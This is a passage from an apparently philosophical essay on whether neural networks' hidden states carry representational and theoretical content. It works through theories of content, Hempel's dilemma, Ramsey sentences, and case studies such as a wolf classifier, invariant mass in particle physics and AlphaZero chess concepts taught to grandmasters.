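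The same approach would work for the wolf unit, using extra photographs of wolves on grass and dogs in snow. If the unit responded only to snow, the experiment would rule out wolves as the cause of its response. But this unit responds to both wolves and snow, and even a complete list of what activates it would not show which responses are mistakes.

### Structural theories

Structural theories base content on a resemblance between patterns. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes this as pairing internal states with things in the world so that relations between the states match relations between the things. For example, a rat's brain contains place cells, each most active in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be strongly connected, and several models of route planning suggest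 how the brain could use these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

The wolf unit has too little structure for a structural theory to determine what it represents, because it is either on or off, and so matches anything that is sometimes present and sometimes absent. A structural theorist would have to look at the whole layer. The layer mirrors similarities between animals if its representations of wolves lie close to those of foxes and far from those of cows, whatever the background. If they instead lie close to those of ski slopes and frozen lakes, it mirrors similarities between landscapes.

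Matching structures are easy to find, which is the problem Newman raised for Russell. Williams discusses a study of language models whose hidden representations of colour words partly mirrored the similarities between the colours. The match might be a coincidence, or it might arise because the way people write about colours has a similar structure. In the second case, the models might be using only the structure of the text.

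Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate the second worry with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate one of the islanders, but it has no way of connecting the word "coconut" with coconuts. Williams replies that a system's states could still have content if they correspond to the world and the system exploits that correspondence, meaning that its success at some task depends on how close the correspondence is. Williams thinks language models might meet this condition, but it is hard to see how a system that only receives and produces text could perform a task that involves coconuts.

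Researchers could test whether a network exploits the match between a hidden layer's layout and the structure of what it represents by gradually distorting the layout and checking whether performance falls as the match worsens. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends drawing on structural theories for methods that do not rely on information alone.

### Teleofunctional theories

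In teleofunctional theories, a state's content depends on what the state is for. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because natural selection favoured them for pumping. In Ruth Millikan's classical version, a state is about whatever it has the function of indicating or helping the organism respond to. This allows for error, because a state can fail to perform its function.

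The wolf unit has a comparable history, because training adjusted its weights to reduce errors in telling wolves from dogs. The later layers use its output to answer "wolf". If a state's content depends on how the rest of the system uses it, the unit is about wolves, and it misrepresents a dog in snow as a wolf.

But other teleofunctional theories focus on what a state normally detects. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that supporters of one such theory, associated with Karen Neander, usually don't count it as misrepresentation when a detector works properly in an unfavorable environment. On their view, the unit correctly detected the white ground it learned to respond to, and the answer was wrong because the photograph was unusual. According to *Making AI Intelligible*, Fodor objected that functions leave content indeterminate, and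 the wolf unit seems to be an example.

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating an exact physical copy of a person. This "Swampman" would behave like the person, but classical teleofunctional theories imply, strangely, that its brain states are not about anything, because it has no history of selection or learning. Nicholas Shea accepts this for the moment of its creation, but argues that its states would acquire content as it learned from feedback. If he is right that learning and design can provide functions, a network's lack of evolutionary history does not prevent its states from having content.

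| Theory | What the unit is about | Is it mistaken about a dog in snow? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (Dretske's information) | A wolf or snow | No |
| Structural | Nothing on its own | Depends on the rest of the layer |
| Teleofunctional, based on use | A wolf | Yes |
| Teleofunctional, based on detection | The visual features it learned to detect | No |

### Criteria that researchers can test

Harding turns conditions that many of these theories share into tests for language models, without choosing between the theories. In one of her examples, a network wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if something in the network can misrepresent a word's part of speech. Her three criteria are information, use and misrepresentation. Yetman proposes four conditions that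 he considers jointly sufficient, without claiming that they are all necessary.

| Criterion | Proposed by | Experiment that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Information: the state carries information about the feature | Harding, Yetman | A probe predicts the feature from the state on new inputs |
| Exploitability: the network is able to use this information | Yetman | A small, simple probe succeeds |
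| Use: the network uses the information for its task | Harding | Erasing the information makes performance worse |
| Behaviour: using the information enables robust behaviour related to the feature | Yetman | The behaviour survives small changes in conditions, but deteriorates or changes when researchers alter the information |
| Role: the state helps cause this behaviour | Yetman | Changing or removing the state changes the behaviour |
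| Misrepresentation: the state can be wrong about the feature | Harding | Setting the state to a wrong value produces the matching error, and correcting a wrong value removes it |

The test for whether a network uses a piece of information has to remove that information without disturbing the rest. The same pattern of activity may carry information about a noun's number and about the structure of the sentence, and erasing one could damage the other. Harding therefore requires that probes for the other properties make roughly the same predictions after the erasure. Researchers also don't know how the later layers read the information, so she requires the erasure to reduce the information available to every probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers.

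The misrepresentation criterion rules out the description of the wolf unit as being about "a wolf or snow", because nothing could make the unit wrong about that. If the unit is about snow, it is wrong about a wolf on grass, even though the network's answer, "wolf", is correct. If it is about wolves, it is wrong about a dog in snow, and so is the network's answer. Harding holds that a state is incorrect because of the incorrect behaviour it leads to, which seems to favour the view that the unit is about wolves.

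This result depends on the task. If a ski resort used the same network to detect snow, treating the answer "wolf" as "snow", its answer for the wolf on grass would be the error. Harding specifies the task in advance and treats representation as relative to it, deliberately avoiding whether a network's states have meaning independently of human interpretation.

Yetman objects to relying on a single task, because a map of Toronto should help to explain journeys between any two points in the city. He also leaves out misrepresentation, because success does not always depend on accuracy. A driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that gets everything else wrong, and one who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost.

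These cases show that an accurate representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for success, but Harding's criterion requires only that a state can be wrong. Without a requirement like this, it is hard to rule out that the state represents "a wolf or snow". Yetman's conditions are therefore better evidence that a network represents something than of what it represents, which fits his neutrality about the latter. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also has no separate misrepresentation criterion, but it has the narrower aim of identifying beliefs, for which it proposes the criteria of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

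### Whether aboutness needs an interpreter

Some philosophers would reject all of these criteria because they leave out the people who interpret the network. Boge argues that without a human interpreter, talk of a network's internal representations is at best metaphorical.

Agent-based accounts of scientific representation support this view. Ronald Giere holds that a model represents its target only because scientists intend it to. He argues that any two things are similar in some way, so someone has to specify which similarities matter. He adds that similarity runs in both directions, whereas a bridge does not represent a model of it. Mauricio Suárez's 2004 account similarly requires a model to allow competent and informed agents to draw inferences about its target.

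Rowbottom and colleagues reply that Giere's reasons show a need for aboutness but not for intentions. If an internal state is about a protein, it does not follow that the protein is about the state. The state can also be about the protein's shape without being about everything else it resembles. The naturalistic theories of content described above explain how brain states can be about things without anyone intending them to be, and Rowbottom and colleagues argue that the same theories can apply to networks. Their main example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes and learned by trial and error to disregard some of the known structures it received as templates.

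This is a good reply to the claim that only intentions could make an internal state about something. The interpreter objection also leads to a regress, because an interpreter's intentions are themselves about something. If all aboutness came from interpretation, those intentions would need another interpreter, and so on. But the reply is only as strong as the naturalistic theories it relies on, and these conflict even over a single hidden unit. The notion of a quasi-representation, which Rowbottom and colleagues use elsewhere, doesn't depend on these theories because it leaves out aboutness.

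If no interpreter is necessary, very simple devices may represent things in the world. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds it plausible that a thermostat represents the current temperature, even if it has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. On this view, premise 3 is easy to satisfy, but a claim about understanding depends more on the other premises.

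Chalmers also argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could be part of "kill humans" or of "don't kill humans". The concept "wolf" is also neither true nor false by itself, so the wolf unit's activation can be wrong only if it means something like "there is a wolf in this photograph".

### Whole networks and their parts

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) argues that a trained network as a whole represents its target because people take its inputs and outputs to stand for real quantities, such as a basketball player's height and points per game. But he argues that there is generally no good reason to think the units and layers in between stand for parts of the target.

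Duede compares networks to highly idealized scientific models. One such model simulates fluids on a two-dimensional grid in discrete time steps. It reproduces large-scale flow patterns, but the grid is not a feature of real fluids.

Duede argues against two common reasons for assigning meanings to a network's parts. One is that each layer builds on the layer before it, as if the network were combining simple concepts into complex ones. For example, in a network that predicts formation enthalpy, a property of materials, researchers found that an early layer grouped chemical elements by their place in the periodic table. They concluded that the network was learning essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that this reasoning assumes the layers have meanings to begin with, since combining mathematical functions is not the same as combining meanings.

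The other reason is that networks, like brains, spread information over many units. Duede replies that if every unit helps to represent everything, changing a single weight or repeating the training changes what each unit contributes, so a unit's meaning would be highly contingent or arbitrary.

The objection to the chemistry example is fair, because the grouping is only a correlation. Interventions such as those on Othello-GPT give a better reason to assign meanings to parts of a hidden representation, so Duede's view needs exceptions at least for networks like that one. The contingency of a unit's meaning also seems less damaging than he suggests. Different languages use different words for snow, and each still means snow. Because of this contingency, researchers have to establish the contents of each trained network separately.

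### Networks as toy models

In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan also compares networks to highly idealized models but draws a more optimistic conclusion. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. Schelling placed counters of two kinds on a checkerboard and moved those with too few neighbours of their own kind. The board became segregated even when the rule for moving encoded only a weak preference for similar neighbours. The model leaves out the moving costs and institutional racism found in real cities.

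Sullivan adopts an interpretive view of representation, on which a model represents its target if a suitable translation key turns facts about the model into true claims about the target. In Schelling's checkerboard model, segregation is inevitable, but the key turns this into the weaker claim that real cities are susceptible to segregation if their residents have the same preferences as the model's agents. The model doesn't have to look like its target. For example, a photograph with inverted colours gives the same information about a person as the original if the viewer knows to invert them back.

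One of Sullivan's examples is a melanoma classifier that receives skin images resized to 299 × 299 pixels. An interpretability method would first identify which features of an image matter most to the classification. The translation key would then turn this into a claim about skin, such as that certain differences in pigmentation may indicate melanoma. Many of the network's internal values might mean nothing by themselves, as Boge argues, but Sullivan needs only the high-level facts to be translatable. She acknowledges that the right key for a given network may be unknown.

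Kieval replies in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that scientists do not use networks the way they use toy models. They learn from a toy model by dividing it into parts and interpreting each part as standing for something, as they do with the counters and squares on Schelling's board. When they use a generic network, built with few assumptions about its target, they usually just read off the prediction.

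Kieval considers substantive and deflationary accounts of representation. On substantive accounts, a model represents its target because of a relation such as similarity, which modellers establish by interpreting the model's parts. Generic networks fail this condition because nobody interprets their parts. Deflationary accounts require only that scientists be justified in using the model to draw conclusions about the target. But one prominent deflationary account still requires them to interpret the model's elements in light of what they know about the target, so generic networks fail here too. If any inference from a prediction to the world were enough, Kieval worries that the concept of representation would become trivial.

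Kieval's solution is to build theory into the network. AlphaFold 2's design, for example, imposes the triangle inequality on its estimates of the distances between amino acids. If A is 4 units from B and B is 5 units from C, then A cannot be more than 9 units from C. He calls such constraints an "indirect characterization" of the target. They give scientists some reason to think that the network's internal states track real structure, even if nobody can tell what each state means.

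Such constraints can make a network more trustworthy, but they don't determine what any of its states is about. The triangle inequality, for example, applies to distances between cities as well as between amino acids. Kieval's argument also concerns whether scientists can use a network to represent something. He remarks that a network is itself the user of its learned representations, so a state might be about wolves because of its role in the network, even if no scientist could interpret it. On Sullivan's view, people supply a translation key, which can explain how they learn from a network, but an argument about the network's own understanding requires that its states have content without that key.

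### Disputes that experiments could move

Researchers could test Duede's claim one network at a time by changing parts of the hidden representation and checking for the specific effects expected from what those parts supposedly mean. To test Kieval's proposal, they could train a generic network and a theoretically constrained one on the same data, then compare how well their internal states track the target in unfamiliar cases. Williams's condition is also partly empirical. Researchers can measure whether success depends on a structural match, but they would still need to decide whether a text-only task can involve the world.

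No experiment on the network would settle certain other disagreements. Suppose someone sets the weights of a second network at random, and they all happen to match those of the trained wolf classifier. The two networks respond identically to every photograph and every intervention, so a causal theory based on their current responses treats them alike. On a classical teleofunctional theory, only the trained network has a unit that is about anything. Experiments can't settle the interpreter objection either, because a network computes the same outputs whether or not anyone interprets them.

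Whether to accept premise 3 therefore depends partly on which theory of content one holds. People who think that learning and use can give brain states their content have good reason to accept the premise for some networks, including the Othello network trained on synthetic games. Those who think that content always requires an interpreter will reject it for every network, however much researchers learn about the network's internal workings.

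## What would make hidden content theoretical

Premise 4 requires content that plays the role of a scientific posit, such as mass or the gene. A hidden unit that responds to wolves may be about wolves without being a theory of wolves. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what role posits play, and one of their arguments seems to show that posits play none.

### The theoretician's dilemma

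In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers divided the vocabulary of science in two. Observational terms, such as "red" or "warmer than", apply to things people can check by looking or with a simple measurement, and theoretical terms, such as "electron", apply to things they can't. The boundary is blurred because better instruments keep moving it. In a neural network, inputs and outputs roughly correspond to observational terms, and hidden variables to theoretical ones. What counts as observed then depends on the network. People can see a dog, but a network that receives only pixel values has to infer from them that a dog is there.

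The philosopher Carl Hempel set out the "theoretician's dilemma" in 1958, an argument that science doesn't need theoretical terms. It assumes that these terms exist to connect some observations with others. If they fail to do this, they are unnecessary. If they succeed, some law leads from the earlier observations to the later ones, and scientists could use that law directly and drop the terms.

In the XOR network, dropping the hidden variables takes one line:

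y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1))

Replacing h₁ and h₂ with their expressions in terms of the inputs eliminates both variables and leaves the predictions unchanged. The same substitution works for any network whose hidden states depend only on its inputs, though the resulting formula may be enormous. A sceptic who says the hidden states are only the inputs re-encoded is therefore right in a literal sense.

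Hempel answered the dilemma by denying that theoretical terms serve only this one purpose. White phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin and catches fire at about 30 °C. If a theory contains only the claims that white phosphorus has these properties, no observational law follows from it, since other substances might smell of garlic without catching fire at that temperature. But a chemist whose sample smells of garlic and dissolves in turpentine has good reason to think that it is white phosphorus, and so to expect it to catch fire at about 30 °C. Without the term "white phosphorus", the theory no longer supports this inference.

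Theoretical terms also make a theory easier to extend. Suppose the braking program described earlier combines tyre age and air temperature into a single number, grip. Eliminating grip would not change its predictions of braking distance. But someone with the notion of grip could predict how fast a car can take a bend by learning only how grip limits that speed, rather than collecting new data for every combination of tyre age and temperature.

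### The Ramsey sentence of a small network

In 1929, Frank Ramsey proposed a way to state what a theory claims without using its theoretical terms. One replaces each term with a variable and says that something exists that fits the description. "Electrons do such and such" becomes "there are things that do such and such". The result, called a Ramsey sentence, implies the same observational statements as the original theory.

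For a network with a hidden map r and a readout g, the simplest version is:

*There are functions r and g such that, for every input x, the output is y = g(r(x)).*

An output can be written as g(r(x)) whenever the input x determines it, because r could leave x unchanged and g could compute the output from x. Being able to write the output this way is therefore almost no evidence that a network has discovered a hidden quantity r.

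Bertrand Russell thought that science reveals only the structure of the unobserved world, meaning the pattern of relations between things and not what the things are like. Max Newman objected that any collection with enough objects has any structure we like. Given seven teacups, for example, we can define a relation between them that matches "is a parent of" in a family of seven. So if we say only that *some* relation with a certain structure exists, we say little more than how many objects there are. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman pointed out in 1985 that the same problem affects Ramsey sentences.

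The sentence has more content if it restricts r. Suppose x stands for the age of the tyres and the air temperature, and r(x) must be a single number. That requirement alone adds nothing, because one number can store two. For example, interleaving the digits of 3.7 and 1.2 gives 31.72, from which g could recover both. Requiring r to be continuous, so that small changes in x cause only small changes in r, rules out interleaving. If the first number changed from 3.9 to 4.0 while the second stayed at 1.2, the stored number would jump from 31.92 to 41.02. By a theorem in topology, no continuous function can give every pair of numbers a different number, so r must give some different conditions the same number.

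Finally, require the same r to appear in two laws:

d = g₁(s, r(x)) and c = g₂(b, r(x))

Here d is the braking distance from speed s, and c is the highest speed at which the car can take a bend of radius b. Suppose also that a higher r always means a shorter stop and a faster bend. This sentence could easily be false. If worn tyres at 10 °C and new tyres at −5 °C both stop the car from 50 km/h in 20 metres, they must have the same r. The two sets must then also match in braking distance from 100 km/h and in top speed through any given bend. If one set can take a bend faster than the other, no such r exists.

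In textbook physics, where r is the coefficient of friction, the car would stop from 100 km/h in 80 metres and could take a bend with a 50-metre radius at up to 56 km/h. The Ramsey sentence implies that one quantity governs both stopping and cornering, which is a substantial claim about cars. It does not pick out the coefficient of friction as that quantity, because the coefficient's square or logarithm would work just as well if g₁ and g₂ changed to match.

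Defenders of Ramsey sentences often add that the relations must be natural or causal, not just any that fit. This helps to answer the sceptic who says that a hidden variable only re-encodes the inputs. If a road crew spreads sand on ice, the grip increases although the tyres and the temperature stay the same. The network would still compute the old value of r, and so mispredict both the stop and the bend. That value depends only on the network's inputs, which are evidence for the grip but do not determine it.

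### Churchland's weights and prototypes

Paul Churchland argued in 1989 that a person's theory of the world consists of the strengths of the connections in their brain, whereas Hempel and Ramsey thought of theories as sets of sentences. Churchland used artificial networks as a model, including one that distinguished the sonar echoes of mines from those of rocks. Training had divided its latent space into two regions, each organized around a prototype, the hidden representation of a typical mine or rock. In his view, explanatory understanding is the activation of such a learned prototype. For example, someone who comes to understand light as a wave applies to it a prototype they first learned from water or sound.

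The example of light shows the appeal of this view, since the prototype comes with expectations, such as interference, that nobody had in mind when they first applied it. The view also makes sense of how experts can recognize what is wrong with an engine or a patient before they can put it into words. But if a network's weights are its theory, then the nine numbers in the XOR network are a theory too, and so are the weights of a network that has merely memorized its training data. Churchland's account describes the form a theory might take in a network, but premise 4 also requires a way to tell which networks have one.

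Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a different objection in the 1990s. Churchland proposed that two people share a concept if it occupies the same position in their activation spaces. But two brains don't have the same number of neurons, so their spaces have different axes, and it is unclear what "the same position" could mean. One could match the axes by what they stand for, such as brightness, but this would presuppose the kind of content the account was meant to explain.

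Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in 2000 that networks can be compared by the distances between points instead of the points' positions. Suppose a network with one hidden unit places red at 0, orange at 1 and blue at 5. The distances are 1 between red and orange, 4 between orange and blue, and 5 between red and blue. A network with two hidden units might place the same colours at (0, 0), (1.2, 1.6) and (6, 8), where the distances are 2, 8 and 10. The networks have different axes, but the correlation between their distances is 1.

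Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort colour samples into categories from measurements of the light that the samples reflect. They varied the encoding of the measurements and the number of hidden units, then compared the networks by correlating their distances between all pairs of samples. Networks with different encodings and numbers of hidden units arranged the colours similarly.

This method is a good answer to the charge that such spaces cannot be compared. It leaves open whether networks with matching distances share content, because both networks are given the same samples, and any shared content may come largely from that common link to the world rather than from the distances. The method also has little bearing on premise 4. Two sonar networks could arrange echoes identically, and "mine" could still be only a label for one kind of echo.

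### Theory that goes into training

Recent writers mostly discuss whole trained models rather than single hidden states. They use "theory" both for the knowledge that people put into training and for what the trained model contains, and some apparent disagreements come from mixing up the two.

In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) focuses mainly on what goes into machine learning. Andrews argues that no induction is free of theory, because observations support a generalization only together with background assumptions, as philosophers have recognized since David Hume. The argument is a reply to some scientists and philosophers who claim that machine learning can draw conclusions from data without theory.

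The "no free lunch" theorems of statistical learning theory support a related point. Suppose somebody knows whether two of three mushrooms are poisonous and has to guess about the third. There are eight possible combinations of poisonous and edible. If all eight are equally likely, the third mushroom is poisonous half the time whatever the first two are like, and no method of guessing does better than chance. A method can beat chance only if some combinations are more likely than others, for example because mushrooms that look alike tend to be alike. The theorems generalize this result by showing that all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible environments.

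In Termine, Ratti and Facchini's *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, the thesis sounds like the opposite. They argue that people can build accurate models while ignoring the theory of the field in question. They compare trained models to phenomenological models, which scientists fit to measurements in a convenient mathematical form. Such models are useful for prediction but posit no underlying structure and explain little. A well-known example from physics is Rydberg's formula for the wavelengths λ of the light that hydrogen emits:

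1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

The Rydberg formula gives hydrogen's red line at 656 nanometres when n₁ = 2 and n₂ = 3. Rydberg published it in the 1880s without knowing why it used whole numbers. Niels Bohr explained them in his 1913 atomic model as labels for the orbits an electron can occupy.

Termine and colleagues contrast a trained network with the standard model of an epidemic, which divides people into susceptible, infected and removed. Writing the epidemic model's equations requires some idea of how infections spread. But an engineer could retrain a network that finds signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans to find arthritis in images of knees, adjusting a few settings on purely technical grounds. Termine and colleagues call such steps "theory-indifferent". Theory may still get into the model through the data, because people who knew some medicine chose and labelled the images. They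 call this "theory-infection" and do not count it as part of building the model.

Much of the conflict comes from how broadly Andrews uses the word "theory". The brain network is built on the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same wherever it appears in the image. Without these assumptions it would probably learn much less from the same scans, so Andrews is right that it isn't free of theory. But they are about images, not brains, which is why the network can be reused for knees. Termine and colleagues also accept that domain theory sometimes goes into the design, as with AlphaFold, and that scientists always need it to use a model.

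Attempts to find new particles suggest that leaving out domain theory has a drawback. The main example in Boge and de Regt's *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics* is an autoencoder that learned to reconstruct images of jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision. If it reconstructs a new image badly, the image may show something unknown. In simulations that used jets from top quarks as the unknown, this worked even when up to 10% of the training images showed such jets.

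When a later team instead trained the autoencoder on top-quark jets and used it to pick out ordinary jets, it did worse than chance. Top-quark jets have more structure than ordinary jets, so the original autoencoder had probably been flagging complicated images rather than unfamiliar ones. Another team found that the best settings depended on the kind of anomaly. Boge and de Regt conclude that a reliable search needs some expectation of what an anomaly might look like.

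### Theory that comes out of training

We can't infer how much theory a trained network contains from how much its builders put in. Freeborn's Keplerian network had most of an orbital theory built in and added only a few numbers. Othello-GPT had no information about the board built in, yet it came to represent the state of the board. Termine and colleagues are right about how people build models, but the comparison with phenomenological models does not show that a trained network contains only a convenient curve. Training may have produced a state that corresponds to an underlying structure even though the builders posited none.

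In *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning*, Norelli, Votsis and Williamson (2025) argue that learned models can be theories. They oppose James Bogen and James Woodward, who held that theories explain stable phenomena, such as the melting point of lead, and not the scattered thermometer readings from which scientists estimate it. Norelli and colleagues reply that learned models connect directly with data, because people derive the models from data and test their predictions against new data. They add that something is a theory because it represents, generalizes and explains, and that models that do this on a smaller scale, such as Bohr's model of hydrogen, count as low-level theories.

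Explanation is the difficult part. Norelli and colleagues give the example of a network that distinguishes malignant from benign lung nodules in scans. It still performed well when the two groups were matched for size, so it must have been using something else, such as texture or shape. They admit that nobody knows which feature it used, and they call the network explanatory only in a minimal sense. Even that may claim too much. Researchers learned that size matters less than doctors thought by testing the network on specially chosen nodules. The finding is valuable, but it does not show that any internal state of the network carries that content.

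Norelli and colleagues' other medical example is a different kind of model, which predicts lung cancer from smoking history and symptoms. It identified chest pain as important, and they say the model supports counterfactuals because a patient without chest pain would have a lower estimated risk. The estimate would be lower, but taking a painkiller would relieve the pain without removing the cancer. The model compares people with and without pain, whereas an explanatory theory should also predict what would happen if somebody removed the pain. Their third example, a causal Bayesian network, does better because it represents which variables affect which. It can therefore distinguish seeing that a sprinkler is off from turning it off.

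The theory that researchers bring to machine learning might still limit what it can produce. Emanuele Ratti argued in 2020 that machine learning cannot change the basic concepts of molecular biology, because biologists use those concepts to label the data and judge the results. Champion replies in *Strong Novelty Regained* that one can use a concept to label something without understanding it. Researchers can label the places where earthquake aftershocks occurred without knowing how aftershocks depend on the main shock. This reply seems right, and BACON.4 is a small, early example. It received the names of substances as labels and returned their specific heats, which the names did not contain.

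### Proxies for concepts

A trained network may also contain what Boge calls a functional concept proxy, which plays the same causal roles as a concept would within a certain set of tasks, but not outside that set. The proxy doesn't have to be a single unit, or even something that people can interpret.

Boge's main evidence comes from two studies by David Bau and colleagues. In 2017 they examined networks that had learned to classify scenes. They compared the parts of an image that strongly activated a unit with the parts people had marked as showing a certain object. Some units matched dogs, although the networks had been trained only on whole scenes. In 2018 they studied a network that generates pictures, including pictures of churches with trees. When they switched off the units that matched trees, the trees gradually disappeared from the pictures.

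The units affect the output as a concept of a tree might, but Boge gives reasons not to call them concepts. People connect "dog" with legs, fur and barking, and can add new connections throughout their lives. A student may begin with only a vague idea that epigenetics has something to do with genetics and end up with a rich concept. Training a network for a single objective does little to encourage such connections, and small changes to a task can reveal that they are missing. This matters for premise 4 because such connections are much of what makes a concept theoretical. Someone who used "mass" correctly in one kind of calculation, but did not know that it is related to weight or to how hard things are to push, would have only part of the concept.

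In particle physics, the candidate is a different kind of mass. When an unstable particle decays into two photons, physicists can calculate its mass from their energies E and momenta **p**, in units where the speed of light is 1:

M² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |**p**₁ + **p**₂|²

Two photons of 62.5 GeV each that fly off in opposite directions have a combined mass of 125 GeV, the mass of the Higgs boson. Opposite photons of 100 and 39 GeV have the same combined mass, to the nearest GeV. Grouping collisions by this "invariant" mass therefore puts together some that produce quite different detector readings.

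Boge and de Regt describe networks that learned to distinguish collisions of interest from the background using only basic measurements, and that did no better when physicists also supplied quantities such as the invariant mass. In 2018, Spencer Chang and colleagues reweighted the training data so that the distribution of the invariant mass became flat and could not be used to tell the two apart. The distributions of other quantities changed much less, but a network that had been very successful failed.

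Boge and de Regt say that this suggests quite vividly that the network had recovered the mass information by itself. There is good evidence that the network relied on this information, but weaker evidence that it had a hidden variable representing mass, because removing a clue from the data harms any classifier that depends on it, whether or not the classifier computes the mass as a separate step. To establish that there is such a variable, researchers would have to find it in a hidden layer and change it there.

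The physicists could identify what the network had lost only because they already knew about invariant mass. Boge worries most about cases where nobody has the relevant concept. He calls this the Actually Smart Hans Problem, after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. An actually smart Hans would succeed by using a real regularity that people can't recognize, leaving scientists with a discovery they lack the concepts to explain.

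There is some evidence that such regularities exist. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues created a set of images whose only useful features were fragile ones, which a little noise can destroy and people generally do not notice. A network trained on these images still did well on ordinary ones. The features were therefore not an accident of the training set, though a feature that helps to sort photographs falls far short of a new scientific concept.

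### Four marks of theoretical content

These debates suggest four criteria for judging whether a hidden state's content is theoretical. It should go beyond the inputs, so that it could be wrong even if every input were correct. It should link several phenomena, as grip links stopping and cornering. It should support counterfactuals about the target system, not only about the network's output. And it should carry over to problems the network was not trained on. All four are matters of degree, and the table applies them to a face detector, the masses that Lemos and colleagues' network learned for the solar system, and a chess concept.

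| Mark | Face detector | Learned mass | Chess concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes beyond the inputs | Yes, the inputs are pixels | Yes, the inputs are positions and motions | Only by summing up play that is still to come |
| Links several phenomena | Barely | Yes, one number affects the motion of many bodies | Yes, it applies to many different positions |
| Supports counterfactuals | About pictures, not about people | Yes, within limits | Yes, about other possible moves |
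| Carries over to new problems | To other recognition tasks | To later dates, and probably to new bodies | To new positions and new learners |

The face detector is a unit like those Bau and colleagues found for dogs. It goes beyond the pixels, because a realistic mask could activate it when no face was there. It might help the network recognize parties and offices, but only by indicating the same kind of fact about each. It is weakest on counterfactuals. Switching off the tree units produces a picture without trees, but it does not predict the stumps and extra light that would result from cutting the trees down. The detector has conceptual content at most, and there is little reason to call it theoretical.

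A learned mass is a much better candidate for theoretical content. The number for Jupiter affects the predicted motion of the Sun, the other planets and the moons. Doubling it should double Jupiter's predicted pull on all of them, just as doubling Jupiter's real mass would double its real pull. The network's predictions are reliable only if the new value is similar enough to the masses in its training data, and the network does not link mass to scales or rockets. Its designers built in the laws of motion, but that does not make the content any less theoretical, since a student who learned about mass from a textbook also has a theoretical concept.

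### A chess concept taught to grandmasters

DeepMind trained the program AlphaZero to play chess by having it play against itself. AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the network, although it was trained without any human games.

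Other concepts may have no human name. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network, which has 270 million parameters. Probes recovered ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50–65% from the deeper ones. The deeper layers might contain better concepts than ours, or our concepts in a form the probes could not detect.

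Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lacked. To choose which layers to search, they ran 17,184 positions through the network and compared how many independent directions the hidden representations occupied for positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. In two late layers the number was higher for AlphaZero's games, which suggested that these layers might contain something absent from human play.

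They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that a vector in the latent space can represent. To find one, they took a position and compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with continuations that its search had rejected. They then looked for a vector v whose weighted sum with the hidden representation z was at least as high along the preferred line at every step:

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

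For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. Many vectors may satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set most entries to zero. Suppose two hidden units have the values (2, 5) in the preferred line and (2, 3) in the rejected one. Only the second unit differs between the lines, so giving the first any weight would increase the sum without helping to distinguish them.

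Two filters then removed most of the worthless candidates. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that another AI agent improved faster at the relevant positions after studying examples of it. It also had to be novel, meaning that it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. The remaining examples were puzzles with solutions. In one of them, most players would capture a pawn with a rook to continue an attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

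*Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, a 2023 preprint, describes a test with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They first solved puzzles based on certain concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move scored if it matched AlphaZero's choice. Schut and colleagues report that all four grandmasters scored higher on the new puzzles than on the first set, though they call the study preliminary and small.

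Players of this strength have little left to learn from ordinary puzzles, so their improvement is remarkable. But they may have learned something more general than the intended concepts, such as that AlphaZero often regroups quietly instead of attacking directly. Comparing their results on new puzzles about the concepts they had studied with their results on equally difficult puzzles about other concepts would help to distinguish these explanations. Schut and colleagues also say that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways, and suggest that AlphaZero may differ from people mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position. If so, the grandmasters partly learned when to use concepts they already had.

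The study still provides the best evidence among the three cases that hidden content can carry over to new problems. A vector that only fitted quirks of AlphaZero's network would be unlikely to help another program, let alone a world champion. The concept also supports counterfactuals by construction, because it distinguishes what happens after one plan from what would happen after another.

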